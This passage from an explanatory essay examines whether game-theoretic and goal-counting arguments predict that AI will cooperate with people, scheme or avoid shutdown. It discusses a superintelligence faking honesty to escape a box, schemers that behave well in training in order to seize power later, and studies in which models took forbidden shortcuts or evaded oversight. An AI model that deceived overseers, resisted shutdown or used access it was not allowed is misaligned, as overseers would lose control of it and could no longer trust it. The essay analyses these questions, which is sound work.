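and cooperates if m is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A causal reasoner instead takes the chance that the other player cooperates as a fixed number p. Cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always more. A causal reasoner therefore defects whatever the chance of matching, even against an exact copy of itself.

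The choices Hofstadter's friends made give little reason to rely on others choosing as you do. Any two of the twenty, picked at random, had only about a 56 per cent chance of having chosen alike, even though they had similar backgrounds and had read the same letter. A person and a superintelligence would have much less in common, and the argument gets weaker as the AI's reasoning becomes less like ours. An AI that had already worked out what people were going to do would learn nothing more about them from its own choice.

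Two superintelligences might resemble each other more closely, but *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that sharing a decision theory isn't enough to make their choices match, because they could still differ in how they model the situation and what evidence they have about each other. Even if they did cooperate, they would have no reason to include people.

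Hofstadter also describes a game in which clever players might do worse than dull ones. Each of twenty people sits alone with a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is worthwhile if the chance that all nineteen others will do so is above 10 per cent. Hofstadter thinks holding back is obviously right, but he worries that a player who feels a slight doubt will realize that the others probably feel it too, and so have more reason to doubt. A group of sharp logicians could end up pressing sooner than a group of "amiable slowpokes".

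### Programs that read each other

A third approach lets each player inspect the other instead of guessing what it will do. Suppose each side submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. One simple program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it will cooperate, and neither side can gain by submitting something else. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents (2016)* points out, adding a comment to one copy would make them both defect.

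*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. So no other program can exploit FairBot, as long as the system of arithmetic it searches for proofs in doesn't prove falsehoods.

Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so they might seem just as likely to defect. Their cooperation follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

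1. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it.
2. FairBot will then cooperate, which makes P true.
3. The formal system can verify both of these steps from FairBot's code, so it can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove P. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The two programs needn't have the same code or even be written in the same programming language. A version that checks only proofs up to some length also works if the limit is high enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving (2025)* still uses this proof to explain how programs can cooperate.

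Barasz and colleagues think FairBot has a flaw, which is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. FairBot gets 3 in that game but could safely have taken 5. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It looks for this second proof in a slightly stronger formal system, because ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. These are the payoffs to the program on the left:

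| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defects | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all four programs, and it exploits the one that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues defend this exploitation with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and make them much sicker, which would give it a small chance of causing a major outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the virus cooperates by not mutating. Nobody thinks the patient should cooperate in return by spreading it. Barasz and colleagues add that negotiating with the virus might make sense if it could predict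 what its host would do and mutate accordingly.

An agent doesn't have to accept evidential decision theory to benefit from programs like these. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that a causal reasoner could submit one too, because reading the other side's code causally affects what a program does. But it warns that conditional commitments mainly help when both sides already agree on the outcome they want. Here the obvious outcome is 3 each, but if an AI and humanity were dividing up galaxies, each could commit to a different division.

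Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Real agents can't exchange source code with perfect reliability, and the proofs might take impractically long to compute.

### Trust that depends on the AI

These calculations don't depend on what the payoffs stand for. The AI cooperates at a δ of 1/2 or a matching chance above 5/7, whether the payoffs are in digits of pi, paperclips or diamonds. The arguments therefore pass the goal-independence test for nearly any agent that ranks the four outcomes in this order.

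But these arguments do require that the AI's choice affects how people treat it, or at least gives it evidence of how they will. In the repeated game, people must be able to punish the AI, and in the single game, what they do must be connected with what the AI will do. If people can neither punish the AI nor tell whether it will cooperate, they are in the same position as the program that always cooperates, against which PrudentBot defects and scores 5.

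Nate Soares makes this argument in his 2022 essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He is replying to people who hope that a superintelligence will spare humanity because it follows a sophisticated decision theory. Soares favours theories on which an agent should cooperate with a copy of itself in a single prisoner's dilemma. But he says that a paperclip maximizer following such a theory would cooperate only when this led to more paperclips, and would defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

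Soares imagines that people have a paperclip maximizer in a box and offer to release it in return for half the universe. They look through its code, understand some of it, and decide there is a 50 per cent chance it will keep the deal. That would give them a quarter of the universe on average, so they let it out. But they would also have released an AI that looked the same to them and planned to cheat, and that AI would end up with twice as many paperclips. The maximizer has no reason to keep the deal unless people would have kept it in the box if it were going to cheat.

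The prisoner's dilemma can show how well people would have to judge the AI. Suppose they cooperate with probability a if the AI is going to cooperate, and with probability b if it is going to defect. The AI gains by cooperating only if

3a > 1 + 4b

If people trust the AI 80 per cent of the time whatever it plans to do, its expected payoff is 2.4 from cooperating and 4.2 from defecting. If they trust it completely, the gap widens, to 3 and 5. For cooperating to have the higher expected payoff, people who always recognize an honest AI must be fooled by a dishonest one less than half the time. If they are equally good at recognizing both, they must be right more than 5/7 of the time.

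That may be achievable with an AI of modest ability. A superintelligence has a reason to make its honesty easy to check, but Soares thinks it has a stronger reason to fake honesty and would be much better at faking it than people are at detecting fakes. He adds that people who understood a mind well enough to verify its promises could probably build one that would help them without a bargain. This point is less certain, because checking a design can be easier than inventing one.

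### Payment from somewhere else

The best reply to Soares accepts that the people facing the AI may be unable to check it, and relies on other people who can. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that if humanity builds a safe superintelligence, it should use a small part of its resources to simulate many civilizations that are about to build advanced AI. Whenever an AI took over a simulated world, the simulators would see how it treated the people there. An AI that left them alive and free would get ten planets in the real universe, while one that harmed them could expect at most a computer to run on.

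A young AI that has just taken over couldn't be sure whether its world was real. Suppose it assigns probability s to being in one of these simulations. By sparing people, it would gain ten planets if it is in a simulation and give up one planet, Earth, if it isn't. If it values planets equally, it should spare people when 10s is more than 1 − s, that is, when s is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The simulators could also offer more planets or run more simulations.

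The offer meets Soares's condition because the reward depends on what the AI does. It also works for a wide range of goals, since almost any agent has a use for planets. Matolcsi lists some exceptions, including an AI that wants something too cruel for anyone to provide and one that doesn't take simulations seriously. He also accepts that the offer, like the weak motives Greenblatt describes, would do little to protect people during the takeover itself.

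Soares replies in the comments that what matters is whether humans who succeed elsewhere would have enough resources to make the trade, not the number of simulations. He is thinking of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which chance events split the world into branches. If a doomed branch was 75 coin tosses away from success, the successful branches would be such a small share of the total that all their matter together would hardly be enough to trade for one star. Matolcsi answers that the offer could come from any civilization similar enough to ours to have had the same idea, not only from branches that split off recently. Soares agrees that 75 coin tosses fifty years ago would very likely have been enough to change the outcome, since they would have changed who was born. But he thinks that these other civilizations would have a great many doomed worlds to rescue, and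 that AIs elsewhere might make competing offers.

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, pointed out that a victorious AI could also run simulations, to reassure its earlier self that it could safely ignore the humans' offer. He expects people to get a share roughly proportional to their original chance of winning. Matolcsi thinks even a tiny share would be enough to save Earth, and that an AI that values all planets equally wouldn't outbid people willing to give up several planets for one.

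The offer also depends on future humans honouring it. Wei Dai objected that people today can't bind their descendants, who will already be safe and may prefer to use the planets for something else. Matolcsi compared his promise to a child's vow to spend a hundred-millionth of any fortune they make as an adult on action figures. He thinks a rich adult would usually keep that vow.

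## Whether a survey of possible goals tells us about trained AI systems

The pi agent and the paperclip agent were given invented goals for the sake of argument. A real AI system's goals, if it has any, come from training, in which developers repeatedly adjust a network's settings so that it behaves more as they want. Some critics therefore think the goal-independence test addresses the wrong question. It checks whether a conclusion holds for nearly any goal an agent could have, but people need to know whether it holds for the goals that training tends to produce. A conclusion that holds for nearly every possible goal could still be false of every system anyone builds, and one that holds for hardly any could be true of all those systems.

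### Possible goals and likely goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only a claim about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible. It doesn't follow that a superintelligence is about equally likely to have any goal, as some readers assume. A baker could put almost any amount of salt in a loaf, but we can still predict roughly how much the loaves in a shop contain, because bakers want people to buy them. Bostrom doesn't treat all goals as equally likely either, since he expects it to be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one that shares human values.

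The claim that many goals are possible is enough to show that an argument lacks a premise about goals. But to estimate the chance that a particular company's AI will be kind, we need to know how likely its training is to produce each goal. Arguments that AI will be dangerous need the same information. Turner and colleagues' theorem that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown compares numbers of reward functions. It gives the probability that a trained system will avoid shutdown only if training is about equally likely to produce each function.

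### Helping or robbing an old lady

Thorstad uses his own values to show how little such a comparison may tell us. He gives a score of 1 to helping an old lady cross the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the scores would make him a robber. If he adds blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four scores to the four actions. A crime gets the highest score in 18 of them, or 75 per cent, but that doesn't make him 75 per cent likely to commit one. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the percentage without making him any more dangerous.

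Counting possible goals would matter if an agent could easily have ended up with different ones. On what Thorstad considers the most natural reading of the worry about AI, a system that accepts shutdown was lucky, because a slightly different design or training environment might have given it values that favour resisting. He answers that whether such a small change would alter its values depends on how the system learns, which Turner and colleagues don't model. He also expects that a superintelligence would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, even with imperfect training data and an imperfect capacity for moral learning.

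His objection to the count is sound, but his optimistic prediction needs its own evidence. People have evolved sympathies as well as an upbringing, and an AI system starts without those sympathies. Training would have to give it a motive to act on what it learned, and we can't infer from the number of permutations whether training will do that.

### Learning to add

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticized a similar argument about training, which the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had discussed in a report on scheming. A schemer is an AI that behaves well during training so that it can later gain power and pursue some other goal. Nearly any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas an AI that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, so according to the argument,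 training will probably produce one. Carlsmith himself prefers a looser version, that scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think training avoids it.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems. A function can assign any of 19,999 possible sums to each of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers with up to four digits, so an astronomically large number of functions give the right answers to all 992 problems. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly everything else. If training picked one of them at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems. But networks trained this way do learn to answer problems they haven't seen.

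Networks can also learn functions that generalize badly. Another group of researchers deliberately trained networks that classified the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples. The parameter settings of these networks were often close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope argue that inferring a trained system's goals from a survey of possible goals misuses the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. They point out that the principle works for dice because manufacturers make each face equally likely to land up, but nobody has designed training to choose evenly among all the functions that fit the data. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

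Their critics, who include the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, accept that networks learn to add but think Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Many versions of a network, each with different settings, can follow the same rule, and more versions usually follow a simple rule than a complicated one. Suppose a network has 20 settings, each either 0 or 1. A simple rule that fixes only five of them leaves 15 free, so 32,768 versions of the network follow it. A complicated rule that fixes 15 leaves five free, so only 32 versions do. Counting versions therefore favours simple rules such as addition. The critics think it still favours unwanted goals, because many goals are at least as simple as helpfulness.

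A sceptic in the same discussion asked what counting the possibilities adds if simplicity decides the matter. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that it lands heads about 60 per cent of the time. A defender answered that counting is still legitimate if we weight each possibility by its probability. This is true, but most of the disagreement is about those probabilities.

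Another reply distinguishes memorizing from scheming. A network that has only memorized its training problems fails on new ones. A schemer would do well on the new ones too, because it understands that good answers help it achieve its goal. One critic argues that nearly any goal is therefore compatible with success in training. The same critic accepts that counting provides negligible evidence if AI systems can't yet scheme in this way, and that scheming takes more computation, since the system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. Networks' success at addition is therefore good evidence against a simple count of functions, but weaker evidence about a system that already understands its training and plans ahead.

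### A starting estimate

How common an unwanted goal appears to be also depends on how we list the possibilities. A 2026 LessWrong post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw a circle and, inside it, an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. Then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that it is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose it:

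- If we pick its two endpoints at random on the circle, the chance is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the chance is 1/2.
- If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the chance is 1/4.

Each method treats its own possibilities as equally likely, and we can't tell from the word "random" which method to use. The post argues that estimates of how many possible AI goals are friendly have the same problem, so researchers should study the process that selects the goals.

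A commenter objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any list that didn't single out human happiness in advance. The author replied that this only counts the possible ways of listing goals. The author added that most DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it no legs, but evolution has readily produced legs. We don't know how hard it is to build a training process that produces friendliness as reliably as evolution produces legs.

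Despite this disagreement, both accept that counting provides some evidence. The commenter treats it as a starting estimate and thinks almost all the work lies in finding out how training changes it. The commenter illustrates this with figures that are admittedly invented. A randomly chosen network that happened to be superintelligent would have an astronomically small chance of being friendly. Training on human data would raise this to about 20 per cent, and further training to perhaps 50 per cent. The author thinks the starting estimate should carry less weight the further it is from how developers actually train systems.

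People who start with different estimates of how likely a system is to be safe will come to agree if the evidence is strong enough, but good behaviour that an unsafe system could imitate won't resolve their disagreement. Suppose the odds that a system's goal is safe are initially 1 to 1,000, and developers then observe behaviour that is 10,000 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. The odds become 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent in favour of safety. But if an unsafe system would produce the same behaviour half the time in order to look safe, the evidence can at most double the odds, to 1 to 500.

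### Goals that fit the training

Another approach is to survey only the goals that are consistent with the agent's behaviour in training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the set of training-compatible goals as every reward function for which that behaviour would have been optimal. In their example, an agent playing the video game CoinRun was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fit both "get the coin" and "get to the end". When researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

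Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that none of the states it can reach from there occurred in training. Training therefore doesn't limit what rewards the agent's goal can assign to those states, so swapping the rewards turns one goal compatible with training into another.

If the agent shuts down, it collects the shutdown state's reward once. If it carries on, it can reach *n* other states and return to any of them repeatedly. Suppose the shutdown state has a reward of 10, one of the others has a reward of 2, and repeated visits to that other state yield a total of four times its reward after discounting. Shutting down is better, by 10 to 8. If we swap the two rewards, carrying on is better, by 40 to 2.

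The same swap works for each of the *n* states. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has *n* counterparts that favour carrying on, and no two goals share a counterpart. So the share of training-compatible goals that favour carrying on is at least

n / (n + 1)

which is 90 per cent if there are nine such states. The proof requires a patient agent and rewards that are never negative. If each step brought the agent a loss, it might prefer to stop.

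Krakovna and Kramar make simplifying assumptions that they say need more investigation. The strongest is that the new situation has nothing in common with training. Under this assumption, training does not limit what the goal can be in the states that matter, so a survey of training-compatible goals becomes a survey of all possible goals. The paper also assumes that the agent learns a goal at random from those compatible with training.

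CoinRun gives a reason to doubt that. A participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay points out that researchers fixed the agent's mistake by moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training levels. A huge number of strange goals would have fitted those levels too, but the agent learned to go for the coin. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also concludes that Krakovna and Kramar replace one idealization with another, and calls it an open question whether the most advanced trained systems treat shutdown as a loss at all.

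### Systems that maximize nothing

All these surveys assume that a trained system has a goal and pursues it consistently. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts this. A system can tend to bring something about without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace calls such systems pseudo-agents and includes people among them, since nothing physical can calculate the best option every time. Some pseudo-agents are much further from maximizing than people are. For example, a robot could keep a house tidy by following a vast number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", without tending to look for new ways to make the house tidier or to make itself more consistent.

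Grace also imagines an AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It plans, forecasts and studies the competition, but it doesn't invent a technology for controlling customers' brains, because its designers didn't build it to do that kind of thing. This is a problem for the goal-independence test, in which we replace a system's goal and work out what it would do next. We can do this with an expected utility maximizer, but a system that is a collection of habits may have no single goal to replace.

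Belrose and Pope go further and regard goals as convenient descriptions of behaviour. Even a system with an explicit objective might not pursue that objective in the world. They describe a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest risk. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. That would be useless to patients, but the planner wouldn't start blackmailing administrators to prevent lawsuits, because the scores come from patterns in past medical plans and blackmail wouldn't score best.

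Omohundro answers such doubts by arguing that a clever system will remove its own inconsistencies and so become more like a maximizer. Grace agrees that some pressure exists in this direction but thinks nobody knows how strong it is or where it leads. A system might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides to value them the same as pears, its preferences will still be circular.

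Customers may not want maximizers. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. In 2022, Grace also described a world in which people mostly wanted systems that turn an input into an output, like image generators. That part is now outdated, since companies sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, but such an agent can still be far from a maximizer.

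### What models do when the task changes

The most direct experiment would be to train copies of one model towards different final goals and see whether they choose the same means. Recent studies come close by changing a model's task or testing it at different stages of training.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that policy usually forbade. In one, a cloud service was about to slow down because its budget had run short, and the model could take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. In another, the model had to submit a computing job before a deadline and could use someone else's higher-priority account. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran each model three times on each task under each of eight conditions, for 1,680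 runs in all.

The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Three tasks accounted for 73 of these cases, a rate of about 10 per cent, compared with about 1.4 per cent for the other four. The rates varied even more between models. Two Gemini models took the shortcut in 17 per cent of their runs, and the other eight models did so in about 2 per cent. If nearly any objective led capable agents to the same means, we might expect the rates to be more alike. But the tasks differed in their shortcuts as well as their objectives, so we can't tell from these results how much each contributed to the differences between tasks.

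The rate rose most when the official procedure couldn't work, which left the model no honest way to finish. It was then 15.7 percentage points above the baseline. Telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. This is some evidence that models use forbidden means because they need them, as the convergence thesis would predict. In most of the blocked runs, though, the models did not take the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also caution that the label describes what a model did, not why it did it.

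Training can change the rate a great deal even when the tasks stay the same. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 saved versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think on 76 prompts. The prompts gave the model openings to argue for means such as copying itself or hacking other computers, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
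|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from comparisons of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The rate rose at first, but by the end it was less than half what it had been before the reinforcement learning and the comparisons that preceded it, even though training a model to achieve an objective might be expected to encourage convergent means. In a preliminary test of a larger version, the rate also fell, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

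The exact figures are uncertain because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the answers at the peak, though it agreed on 88 per cent at the end. The model also wrote about these means without any chance to use them. Still, a survey of possible goals would have given the same prediction for all 16 versions.

Some models have evaded human oversight in experiments. However, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes a 2025 criticism that conflicting instructions might explain one of these findings.

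Models also pick up tendencies that serve no goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) put a language model in a simple grid where it sometimes needed a key to open a door. The model reliably fetched the key and reached its destination, but when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the useless key still influenced where it went. Thorstad mentions an earlier, much simpler agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected them and ignored the chests. He expects broader training to make such mistakes rarer. The grid experiment suggests that a language model can still be drawn to something just because it often goes along with a goal. Such tendencies are hard to predict by asking what would be useful to nearly any agent.

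### Predicting from a known goal

A prediction can fail the goal-independence test and still be sound. Someone who knows that a strong program is playing losing chess can predict that it will get rid of its pieces, although hardly any other goal would lead it to do so. Similarly, if developers knew that a superintelligence wanted people to thrive, they could expect it to protect people. Tarsney points out that results resting on substantial assumptions about final goals give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals. But such a result may be more useful than a general one for predicting a particular system, provided the assumptions are true of that system.

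It is difficult to find out whether claims about a trained AI's goals are true. Suppose a company trains an AI to answer customers honestly. The AI may come to value honesty, customers' approval or passing the company's checks. All of these lead to honest answers as long as customers want the truth and someone is checking. To tell them apart, the company would need to see what the AI does when a customer would prefer a lie and the AI believes nobody will notice. It would also need to know how much the AI cares about honesty compared with other things, and whether that would change as the AI became more capable.

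An AI's values might not have to match ours exactly. Thorstad's example of harmless misalignment is a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Grace notes that people's values already differ, and thinks training might bring an AI's values close enough to ours. A system that learns from many examples is less likely to miss something important than a person writing down human values from memory. AI systems that learn to generate faces, for example, hardly ever leave out the nose. Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have learned human values, since its real values could be almost anything.

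The comparison with faces also has a weakness, because a system can generate typical faces without finding the image that scores highest on some measure of being a face. An agent that searches for the best outcome by a learned standard may find one where the standard is wrong, as the hospital planner does when it cancels every operation. How accurate the standard must be depends partly on how hard the system optimizes, so Grace's doubt about maximizers matters here too.

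Known failures of training provide only limited evidence about how often it goes wrong. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, criticizes philosophers who cite a DeepMind list of such failures as evidence against training AI systems on human feedback. Half of the examples are older than that method. Svarc also discusses a paper on systems that learned unintended goals. In one case, a model asked the user a needless question before evaluating an expression. The researchers deliberately designed many of their examples to go wrong and warned that these provide little information about how likely such mistakes are in practice. Like the orthogonality thesis, such examples show that something is possible.

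Developers now also write down values and train models towards them. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, a training document that explains why its Claude models should act in certain ways. Anthropic does not assume that this training will succeed. It asks the models to give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight when their aims conflict, because current models may have flawed values.

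The evidence on how well training with a written document works is mixed. One Claude model did very well in Vaid's experiment, but an earlier one did badly in Prasad and colleagues' tests. Neither experiment can isolate the document's effect, because the models differ in many other ways. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, only one of them with the document, and compare them in situations their training didn't cover.
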